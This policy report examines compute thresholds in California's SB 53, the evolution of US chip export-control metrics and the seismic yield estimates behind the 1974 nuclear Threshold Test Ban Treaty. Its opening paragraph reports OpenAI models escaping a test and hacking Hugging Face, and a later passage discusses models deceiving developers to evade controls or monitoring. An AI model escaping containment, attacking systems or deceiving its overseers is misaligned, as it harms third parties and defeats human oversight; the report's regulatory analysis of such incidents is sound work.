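The state's other review of 2026 began after OpenAI's models escaped a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. SB 53 did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

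On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes within two months. The result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 16 November. The Government Operations Agency prepared it, consulting the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu Agency's reporting, notes that the recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts on them.

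The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the main proposals: state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, emergency shutdown orders, wider incident reporting and a power to limit AI systems that design their own successors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* gives a longer list. Neither list includes a change to the 10^26 line.

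The proposals could still make the 10^26 line more important. The Governor of California describes the new standards as binding on "all AI companies", while UA.News describes them as rules for major developers of advanced models. If the narrower description is right, legislators will have to define a major developer, and the definitions in SB 53 are the obvious ones to reuse. Crossing 10^26 would then bring compulsory testing and the risk of a shutdown order, whereas it now brings mainly publication and reporting requirements. Developers would have a much stronger reason to choose the method of counting compute that gives the lower figure.

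One recommendation would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. This differs from training compute because it includes compute used by AI agents that write code, design experiments and analyse results. The state would need to decide what to count, since automation ranges from an engineer using a coding assistant for an hour to an agent running experiments overnight. Without a rule, two companies that use AI in the same way could report very different totals.

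According to published accounts, the reporting gap comes from the law's definition of an incident, not from the compute line. CalMatters explains that SB 53 requires reports only when someone has died or been injured, or when a catastrophic risk has materialised. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single event. A hack that steals data and injures nobody will usually fall well short of these thresholds.

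The California Legislature's definition has one more category, which requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The category excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. A test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to provoke deception, so an escape from such a test might qualify if the model also misled its developer. But a model can escape a test environment without deceiving anyone, and a developer could reasonably dispute how much the episode increased the risk.

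The November recommendations would widen the definition of an incident and cut the reporting period from 15 days to 48 hours. But SB 53 requires developers to report only incidents that involve a frontier model. It encourages them to report incidents with models under the 10^26 FLOP line but does not require it. If legislators widen the definition and leave the line where it is, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could carry out the same attack as one trained with 1.1 × 10^26, and only the second attack would have to be reported to the state. This would matter a great deal if Sam McCandlish is right that most of Anthropic's models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP.

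SB 53's whistleblower protection does not have this gap, because it uses the term "foundation model" where the other parts of the law use "frontier model". Once a company has trained one model above the line, its safety staff are protected when they report a catastrophic danger from any of its foundation models, including those below the line. An error in measuring one model's compute therefore does not affect this protection, as long as the company has another model clearly above 10^26.

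### Has the line lost its construct validity?

Critics argue that the 10^26 line no longer identifies the models legislators wanted to watch, because better algorithms and reasoning training both raise capability with little or no extra compute. A developer could take a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, use another 10 percent of that compute for reasoning training (more than Epoch AI thinks o1 needed), and have a much stronger model at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, still under the line.

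How much California's line has weakened depends on whether we count from October 2023, when the federal order set the same number, or from September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53. The table uses two of the efficiency rates from the previous section to show how much compute in January 2027 would match a 10^26 run from each date.

| Efficiency gain per year | Equivalent of a 10^26 run from October 2023 (FLOP) | Equivalent of a 10^26 run from September 2025 (FLOP) |
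| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 3.4 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

If the line was meant to mark a fixed level of capability, it is now too high by a factor of about 4 to 9 counting from the more recent date, and by a factor of 30 or more counting from the earlier one. These figures assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for training runs of every size, which Gundlach and colleagues found doubtful. The line would still be too high at any plausible rate.

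But legislators wrote that the law should follow the frontier and avoid burdening smaller companies behind it, which does not clearly ask for a fixed level of capability. They also acknowledged that models behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in future, and left those to later legislation. By this standard, the threshold has not failed if it misses a model that matches the best of 2023 at a hundredth of the cost, because that model is no longer at the frontier.

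The charge is more serious if leading models fall under 10^26, and the evidence on that is mixed. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above the line by the start of 2027, which would suggest that the line still covers much of the frontier. McCandlish's unverified statement suggests otherwise for one leading company. Settling the question would require comparing reported compute totals with capabilities across companies. California's law does not require developers to disclose those totals, so the department has to judge the line without them.

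The argument about reasoning training may also weaken with time. It depends on the extra compute being small, as it was for o1, but by 2025 developers were increasing that compute much faster than compute for the rest of training. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, so a developer that uses as much compute for it as for pre-training doubles its total.

### The first-filter reply and Anthropic's proposal

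People can accept all of this and still defend the line. Heim and Koessler recommended compute only as a simple first filter, and SB 53 works roughly this way. A large developer whose model passes 10^26 must explain in its safety framework how it assesses whether the model's capabilities could cause a catastrophe.

This is a good argument for using compute but a weaker one for setting the line at 10^26. A first filter has to pass dangerous models on to the later tests. Missing a dangerous model is worse than admitting a harmless one, because SB 53 then requires no framework, transparency report or incident report for that model, while the developer of a harmless model just writes some extra documents, many of which large companies already publish. The threshold should therefore be lower than the level at which legislators expect danger to begin.

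The usual objection to a lower line is its effect on small developers. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a 10^25 run costs about $7 million, which many start-ups could afford. To spare small developers, Anthropic has proposed starting at 10^25 for large developers only. If California kept its $500 million revenue test, a start-up with a model at 3 × 10^25 would still have no obligations, while a company with billions in sales would have to treat the same model as a frontier model. The revenue test would protect small companies, so the compute line would only have to identify frontier models.

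The proposal would add little burden for most large developers, since they already face a 10^25 line for models they sell in Europe. Anthropic would be covered too, and if its models mostly fall between 10^25 and 10^26, it would have to report more than it does now. It may also gain if its competitors have to publish as much as it does, but neither effect bears on the proposal's merits.

Lowering California's line to the EU's 10^25 FLOP would not make the two lines cover the same models. A developer's total might be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in Europe, including 2 × 10^24 for private synthetic data. If California let the developer exclude that compute, its total there would be 9 × 10^24, below the new line. To make the two lines agree, legislators would have to adopt the Commission's counting rules as well as its number.

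A lower threshold would still miss many distilled models, such as the student in the earlier example, and its benefit would be temporary. A tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or about 25 months if it improves threefold. California's yearly review is frequent enough to keep up with either rate, but only if the Legislature acts on the department's recommendations.

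## US chip export controls and their changing measure of performance

The United States has used calculated performance to control computer exports since 1991, and it has rewritten the calculation several times as hardware changed. The Commerce Department requires a licence to sell fast computers and chips to certain countries because this hardware can help with nuclear weapons design and other military work. Its rules rate hardware by speed, in operations per second, rather than by the total number of operations in a training run.

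*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) gives three conditions that must hold for export controls on fast computers to work: some important military problems require such computers, some countries of concern are able to work on those problems, and the computers have features that a government can control. A performance formula helps only with the third condition.

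### Composite theoretical performance

Commerce's first measure was composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Exporters calculated it from a computer's design in three steps. First they found the rate R at which each computing element could add or multiply. Then they adjusted the rate for word length, the number of bits W in each number:

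TP = R × (1/3 + W / 96)

An operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full, one on 32-bit numbers counted as two thirds, and one on 16-bit numbers as half. Finally they combined the elements, starting with the fastest:

CTP = TP1 + C2 × TP2 + ... + Cn × TPn

The coefficients C allow for the time processors lose in sharing work. For processors that share memory, C is 0.75, so four processors rated at 4,000 MTOPS each have a combined rating of 4,000 + 3 × 3,000, or 13,000 MTOPS. For processors with separate memories, C falls in steps to 0.30 in very large machines, and slow data links can reduce it further.

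Nobody had to run the computer to get this number, so it was easy to use before a sale. But it was a proxy for the speed a buyer would actually get. In December 1997, a group of officials, industry representatives and academics concluded that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

### Raising the limit

In 1992, exporters needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). From 1996, the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers with different limits. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third tier.

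| Date of change | Limit for these countries (MTOPS) |
| --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 |

The limit rose 974-fold in ten years, nearly doubling every year. The formula for measuring performance stayed the same throughout, so each increase raised the level of performance allowed.

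Officials based the increases on what manufacturers expected to sell. In August 2000, they expected computers with eight processors and a rating of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit at 28,000. One argument for this approach is that a country that cannot buy an ordinary computer from an American company will buy it elsewhere. But the forecasts came from companies that wanted to export. In a December 2001 report to Congress, the government justified the 190,000 limit by naming ten companies that it said would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. Congress's auditors contacted all ten for GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making them.

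The auditors also objected that nobody had worked out what a higher limit would allow. A government-sponsored study had listed 172 military applications run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 run on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS. The President's report to Congress in August 2000 discussed only 22 applications. Unlike the sales forecasts, the study's list was relevant to the purpose of the limit, though it is only a rough guide because an application run at 25,000 MTOPS might also run on a slower machine.

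### Clusters of ordinary computers

By 2000, a buyer could get around the 28,000 MTOPS limit by clustering, which means connecting ordinary computers to work on one problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit, from readily available parts. An exporter could sell each computer without a licence because each was far below the limit. Commerce also instructed exporters not to add together the performance of processors connected only by a local network.

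The exporter sells separate machines and the buyer connects them later, so a better formula would not have solved this problem. The 70,000 figure was also uncertain, because GAO warned that multiplying one machine's rating by the number of machines ignores the time a cluster spends distributing tasks and exchanging results.

Government experts disagreed about how much clusters mattered. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". It estimated that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers, and that connecting the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. The State Department also thought that clusters had made the controls unworkable. But the Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance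 computer. A limit on single machines could still work for problems that cannot be divided into parts for separate machines to solve at the same time.

Commerce's technical advisers considered three replacements for MTOPS. Counting processors would be simpler, but experts did not agree on what a processor was. Power use depended on the size of the box and its disk drives as well as on performance. The advisers thought a standard benchmark called Linpack deserved further study, though its results changed with the operating system. Some in the industry warned that designers would find ways around any benchmark. GAO noted that none of the three would solve the clustering problem.

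### Adjusted peak performance

Commerce replaced CTP in April 2006, after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed on a new formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why. CTP gave credit for operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do very quickly for sound and video. As a result, CTP overstated these processors' usefulness for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. It also made them look too similar to vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and which mattered more for national security.

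The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers with at least 64 bits:

APP = W1 × R1 + W2 × R2 + ... + Wn × Rn

Here R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, and W is now a weight, 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT). The weights are rough averages of the share of peak rate that each type of machine achieved on real problems. Commerce set the main limit at 0.75 WT.

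The bureau's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) calculates ratings for several machines. An ordinary processor that runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and performs two operations per cycle has a peak rate of 0.0052 trillion operations per second. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT, so a server with four such processors rates 0.00624 WT. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 4,096 processors of the same speed rates 6.39 WT, more than eight times the limit.

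But if a buyer connects 1,024 of the four-processor servers with Ethernet, the cluster also has 4,096 processors, and its official rating is still 0.00624 WT because the guide assigns such a cluster the APP of its fastest single server. The Cray and the cluster have the same peak arithmetic performance, but their ratings differ by a factor of 1,024. The Cray's special network makes it better at many problems, but Livermore's estimate of a third suggests that its advantage is far less than a thousandfold.

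Commerce therefore deliberately left clusters out. It set a limit that took account of the clusters China had already built, and aimed the controls at specialised machines that few companies could supply. This made the controls easier to enforce, but they no longer restricted much of the computing power that the old limit was meant to deny.

### Carrying the old limits into the new unit

The change of formula also raised the main limit. The first Itanium processor could perform 3.2 billion 64-bit operations per second, so a server with 32 of them comes to about 0.03 WT. Such a server was close to the 190,000 MTOPS limit in 2002 but at only about 4 percent of the new limit under the 2006 rule, so the limit for this type of machine had risen about 24-fold.

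Wassenaar members set the limit for computer technology and software at 0.04 WT, based on manufacturers' projections of the chips that would be in production by the end of 2007. One of those chips was projected to rate 0.0384 WT.

Commerce tried to keep the old coverage only for its minor limits. It looked for a chip whose CTP equaled an old limit, calculated that chip's APP and rounded up. For a limit of 6 MTOPS, it used Intel's 386 processor from the 1980s and arrived at 0.00001 WT. This is a simple form of bridging, which means measuring the same systems by both the old and new methods to convert a limit from one to the other.

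The rounding made the converted limit at least 16 times too generous. For an ordinary processor, 0.00001 WT corresponds to about 33 million 64-bit operations per second, while a 386 with its separate mathematics chip managed one or two million. This did little harm for such old computers. But even without rounding, a conversion based on a single chip would hold only for similar chips, because CTP and APP ranked different designs differently, which was the reason for the change.

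Congress had made it harder to change the measure by writing the old one into law. The defence authorisation act for 1998 required the President to report to Congress before adjusting the "composite theoretical performance" level for exports to countries in the third tier. The government sent Congress a report in February 2006 to justify the new limit in the new unit. Commerce's own rules also contained outdated numbers. Officials had repeatedly overlooked a reference to 500 MTOPS in a section on processing licence applications, although the main control level had passed that figure in 1998.

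Wassenaar members kept raising the APP limit, and the United States adopted one of these increases in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). In August 2026, American regulations still required exporters to state a computer's APP in licence applications.

### A measure for AI chips

APP is a poor measure for AI because it doesn't count the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that developers mostly use to train neural networks. Neural networks tolerate imprecise numbers, and this arithmetic is faster. A chip that could perform only 16-bit operations would have an APP of zero, however fast it was. Commerce had good reason to exclude these operations in 2006, because counting them made cheap processors look better at scientific work than they were.

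In October 2022, Commerce therefore introduced a separate control on advanced chips for China. It used a quantity that it later named total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × B

M is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and B is the bit length of the numbers. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations, whereas California's law doesn't specify whether to count such a step as one operation or two in training runs. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest result.

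Nvidia's A100 has a peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, counting multiplications and additions separately. Its TPP is

312 × 16 = 4,992,

just above the limit of 4,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992. Multiplying by bit length means that a manufacturer can't change the rating just by quoting a different precision, whereas the European Commission counts every training operation equally. Nvidia also advertises doubled speeds for calculations that skip zeros, but Commerce later specified that these do not count. Otherwise the A100 would rate 9,984.

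### The A800 and H800

Under the 2022 control, a chip needed a licence only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The connection speed mattered because developers divide a large training run among thousands of chips, which must constantly share results and spend more time waiting if their connections are slow.

CTP had also accounted for connection speed, but slower connections lowered a machine's rating by degrees. The 2022 rule instead set a cutoff of 600 gigabytes per second, so a chip with links at 599 was exempt however fast its arithmetic was.

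Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It also offered the H800, a version of the newer H100 with its links cut from 900 gigabytes per second. The H800 kept a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Neither chip needed a licence under the new control.

The slower links were a handicap, but engineers could work around it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that ran communication and calculation at the same time. Commerce had measured both quantities correctly, but the rule failed because a moderate cut in one of them exempted a chip from the controls without making it harmless.

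### The performance-density test

Commerce dropped the link condition a year later. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence, so the controls now covered both the A800 and the H800.

An obvious way around that rule was to sell more chips that were each slightly slower. Commerce responded with performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Only silicon made with three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needed a licence if its performance density was 5.92 or more.

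Suppose a manufacturer divides a chip with a TPP of 6,400 and an area of 800 square millimetres into four chips, each with a TPP of 1,600 and an area of 200 square millimetres. Each chip's TPP is under 4,800, but its density is still 8, so it needs a licence. If the manufacturer divides the original into five, each chip has a TPP of 1,280 and needs no licence. The density test makes evasion by splitting harder, because the buyer has to connect more chips, each smaller, but the clustering problem of 2000 remains for chips with a TPP below 1,600.

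Commerce also created a lower band for data-centre chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could sell these chips if they notified Commerce first and it did not object.

The table applies both rules to six Nvidia chips, using Nvidia's published speeds and approximate chip areas.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Performance density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
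| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Exempt | Licence |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | Exempt | Licence |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 64 | 8.7 | Exempt | Notification |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Exempt | Exempt |

The 2023 rule restored the coverage of the A800 and H800 that Commerce had intended a year earlier. It also extended the controls to the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that had never had fast links and so had not been slowed to avoid the 2022 rule. Commerce softened the effect by letting exporters of consumer chips use the notification procedure, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version of the card for China, with a TPP of about 4,700.

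Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the lower band's limit of 2,400, and its density is below 3.2. Because the rule no longer limited link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second. It also gave the chip faster memory than the original H100. Memory speed often limits how quickly a trained model can produce text, so the H20 was more useful for running models than one would expect from its TPP.

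### Changes since 2025

In January 2025, Commerce issued a rule that would have capped the total TPP of chips going to each of a large group of countries at 790 million through 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). That is about 50,000 chips at the H100's rating. The cap would have counted a cluster's chips whether or not anyone had connected them, which neither CTP nor APP did. The rule would also have controlled exports of the parameters of some models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

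In April 2025, Commerce told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. Neither the H20 nor the TPP limits had changed, but Commerce added new measures because the existing ones did not capture what made the chip valuable. A few months later, it reversed its policy and agreed to license H20 sales.

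Commerce used to presume that it would refuse licences to sell the most powerful chips to China. Under a January 2026 rule, it considers applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule also sets conditions, such as testing in the United States and a cap on volume. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with the same TPP as the H100 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

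An H200 chip still needs a licence, because its total processing performance (TPP) is more than three times the 4,800 limit. But a government can relax a threshold without changing the number or the formula, by changing how it treats chips above the threshold. In practice, the TPP at which a Chinese buyer could expect a refusal rose from 4,800 to 21,000. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is still above that level.

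## The 150-kiloton nuclear test limit and estimates from seismic signals

An exporter can work out a chip's rating from its design, but American officials who checked the size of Soviet nuclear tests during the Cold War could not see the weapons or visit the test site. They measured vibrations that had travelled thousands of kilometres through the Earth, then used a formula fitted mostly to American tests to convert them into a yield, the energy an explosion releases.

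President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1974. It prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, equal to the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT and roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit took effect on 31 March 1976. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said they would observe it.

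The 150-kiloton limit came out of a negotiation inside the American government. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150, because he had learned overnight that the defence secretary insisted on at least that much. Distant seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits, and 150 restricted American weapon designers the least. Negotiators also allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because designers cannot predict a weapon's yield exactly.

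*Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a document from the Ford White House, describes the purpose as ending tests of weapons beyond "the fractional-megaton range". Both countries used the two years before the limit took effect to test larger designs. Missiles later became more accurate and so needed less explosive power. Designers also got better at predicting high yields from smaller tests. The limit's construct validity therefore weakened for reasons unrelated to measurement.

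### From ground motion to kilotons

Radiochemical analysis is the most accurate way to measure a test's yield, with an uncertainty of about 10 percent. But it requires access to the test site and can reveal secrets about the weapon's design. The United States instead relied on seismic stations more than 2,000 kilometres from the Soviet tests.

These stations recorded P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air. Analysts calculated a magnitude from each recording:

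magnitude = log10(A / T) + B

A is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, in nanometres, T is the time one wave cycle takes, in seconds, and B corrects for distance. At a given T, a rise of one unit of magnitude means the ground moved ten times as far. Analysts averaged the results from many stations because local rock can strengthen or weaken a signal.

They then converted the magnitude into a yield, using a relation of the form

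magnitude = a + b × log10(Y)

where Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants fitted to explosions of known yield. In the terms used for AI models, this relation is an emulator. Its calibration set consisted of American tests, mostly in Nevada, and some French tests in the Sahara. It contained no Soviet tests, because the Soviet Union had announced the yields of only a few.

### The same explosion at two sites

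An explosion at the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, produces a much stronger signal at a distant station than an explosion of the same yield in Nevada. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes the difference to the rock deep below the two sites. Nevada is geologically young, and the rock beneath it is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of a P wave's energy as the wave travels down. Kazakhstan is old and stable, and the cold, solid rock beneath it passes the wave on with little loss.

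The United States classified the constants it used, but seismologists have published their own. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give relations for both sites, taken from earlier papers:

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(Y)

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log10(Y)

Suppose the Soviet Union exploded a weapon of exactly 150 kilotons. The log10 of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude at a distant station would be

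4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.08.

An analyst who assumed that the explosion had taken place in Nevada would calculate

log10(Y) = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67,

which is about 470 kilotons. The test complied with the treaty, but the estimate is more than three times the limit.

A 150-kiloton test in Nevada produces a magnitude of 5.68, which a Soviet test could reach with only 44 kilotons. If the United States had enforced the treaty with the Nevada relation alone, every Soviet test above 44 kilotons would have looked like a violation. A Soviet analyst who applied the Semipalatinsk relation to Nevada would have made the opposite mistake and estimated a 470-kiloton American test at 150 kilotons.

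This error was there from the beginning, unlike drift in estimates of AI compute, and adding more Nevada tests to the fit would not have reduced it.

The United States had evidence of the problem nine years before the treaty. In 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT under Amchitka, an Alaskan island without Nevada's hot rock. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. *Seismic magnitudes of underground nuclear explosions*, published the year before the treaty, warned that estimates of unknown yields could contain large errors unless seismologists calibrated the site and the network of stations. It also found that explosions in granite moved the ground about three times as much as explosions of the same yield in rocks such as tuff and shale, so an analyst had to know the type of rock around the explosion as well as the rock far below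 it.

### A correction chosen to be cautious

Analysts can correct for the difference between the sites by subtracting a fixed amount, called the bias correction, from the magnitude of each Soviet test before using the Nevada relation. The right amount depends slightly on yield, because the gap between the sites in the published relations is 0.40 magnitude units at 150 kilotons and 0.47 at 10 kilotons. The American government used a single value meant for tests near the limit, so it was less suitable for small ones.

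When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration complained privately to the Soviet government, which rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

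Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the official correction as 0.2 and argue that the evidence available in 1977 supported at least 0.40. Their figure for Semipalatinsk is 0.45. Because magnitude is logarithmic, subtracting a small correction from it removes a large share of the estimated yield. The table applies their Nevada relation, log10(Y) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95, to a magnitude of 6.2, which the largest Soviet tests reached in the years after 1976.

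| Bias correction | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 630 |
| 0.2 | 355 |
| 0.35 | 230 |
| 0.45 | 173 |
| 0.5 | 150 |

The same recording can therefore lead to an estimate of four times the limit or exactly the limit, depending on the correction. If the right correction was 0.45, using 0.2 doubled every estimate, and any Soviet test above about 73 kilotons would have appeared to break the treaty.

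The panel had good reason to be cautious, since missing a violation could have been worse than suspecting one that had not happened. But it built the safety margin into the estimate, so an official who saw "300 kilotons" could not tell how much of that figure came from the signal and how much from the panel's caution. With a guard band, the panel could have reported its best estimate and let officials decide separately how far above 150 kilotons an estimate had to be before they complained.

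The government increased the correction several times over the next decade as evidence accumulated. Each increase lowered the estimates for past tests as well as new ones, while the treaty stayed the same.

### The case that the Soviet Union was cheating

Some critics saw the corrections as a way of excusing violations. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, argued in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* that the Carter administration had introduced the correction in 1977 to avoid challenging the Soviet Union. Tests that had seemed to be around 300 kilotons became compliant once officials recalculated their yields. The foundation accepted that the estimates were uncertain, but thought the pattern of large tests at Shagan River, a site in the Semipalatinsk area, strongly suggested cheating.

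There was some reason for suspicion, because the revisions all favoured the country under investigation and the government kept its constants secret. But the hot rock under Nevada is real, and LONGSHOT had revealed its effect on yield estimates long before any treaty limited test yields.

A stronger argument that the Soviet Union was cheating did not depend on the size of the correction. For about two years after the limit took effect, the largest Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk had magnitudes of around 5.8, but the largest magnitudes then rose to 6.2. Whatever the correction, a rise of 0.4 units corresponds to roughly three times the yield. If the Soviet Union had been testing up to 150 kilotons in the first two years, its largest later tests were about 475 kilotons.

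The conclusion depends on that assumption about the first two years. If the early tests were only about 50 kilotons, the later ones were close to the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the Soviet Union had followed a similar testing pattern at the site in the two years before the treaty, and that it may have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island. Some people also noticed that the rise came around the time the United States changed its official method.

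President Reagan's administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of a "likely violation" of the limit. The director of the arms control agency defended this finding before Congress in 1988 by saying that the United States could not verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet Union was complying. Being unable to prove compliance is a reason to want better measurements, but it doesn't make a violation likely.

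### Checking the correction against other waves

Surface waves provide a check on the bias correction because they travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock beneath Nevada. Evernden and Marsh estimated the yields of 33 Soviet explosions from surface waves, using a formula based on explosions at many sites around the world. Their estimates of the same yields from P waves, using the Nevada relation with no correction, were three to four times as high. The two sets agreed after a correction of 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

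Surface waves can also give a distorted estimate, because an explosion can release stress that has built up naturally in the surrounding rock, which adds a small earthquake to the signal. Evernden and Marsh therefore also used the arrival times of P waves, which travel more slowly through hot rock, and again got 0.45. The agreement is persuasive because the released stress would not affect arrival times in the same way as it affects surface waves.

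They found further support outside seismology. American intelligence agencies believed that new Soviet missiles carried warheads of 300 to 600 kilotons. A correction of 0.2 gave yields of 600 to 800 kilotons for five large Soviet tests before 1976, a size with no known use, while a correction of 0.35 gave 400 to 500. This evidence is weaker because it assumes that the Soviet Union tested those warheads at full power.

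Even with the larger correction, Evernden and Marsh calculated that the five largest tests at Semipalatinsk since 1978 had an average yield of about 175 kilotons. They expected seismological details to explain the excess, and saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues calculated an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest tests from 1976 to 1986, with individual yields between 140 and 176. Their smaller correction, 0.35, should have produced higher yields.

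The two groups must therefore have used different magnitudes or different relations for converting magnitude to yield. The Semipalatinsk relation that Khalturin and colleagues quote gives another result, about 215 kilotons for a magnitude of 6.2, although it may not suit magnitudes averaged in a different way. A bias correction has a definite meaning only when the relation and the method of calculating magnitude are specified.

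These disagreements are small compared with the accusations of Soviet cheating. The article *nuclear test detection*, from the Geophysical Institute in Alaska, notes that people who believed the accusations claimed yields from 260 to 800 kilotons. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory concluded there was no evidence of cheating, and its director told Congress the same in 1985. Livermore designed American nuclear weapons, so it had no obvious interest in making a limit on testing look successful.

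### What a factor of two means

In the 1970s, American officials considered their yield estimates accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Presidents Nixon and Ford judged this accuracy good enough because a programme of tests above the limit would be detected over time, and a single undetected test above it would bring little military advantage.

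Defense Department witnesses later told Congress that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might really be 300. Van der Vink and Paine object that a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 or below. The same random error could equally make the test look larger than 600.

Repeated violations would be harder to hide than a single one. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, a 225-kiloton test has about a 13 percent chance of being estimated at 150 kilotons or less. The chance of this happening three times in a row is about 0.2 percent, but only if the errors vary independently from test to test. If a country knew that its rival's formula halved every estimate, it could test at 225 kilotons for years and appear to comply. The formula applied to Soviet tests instead overestimated their yields, which made legal tests look illegal.

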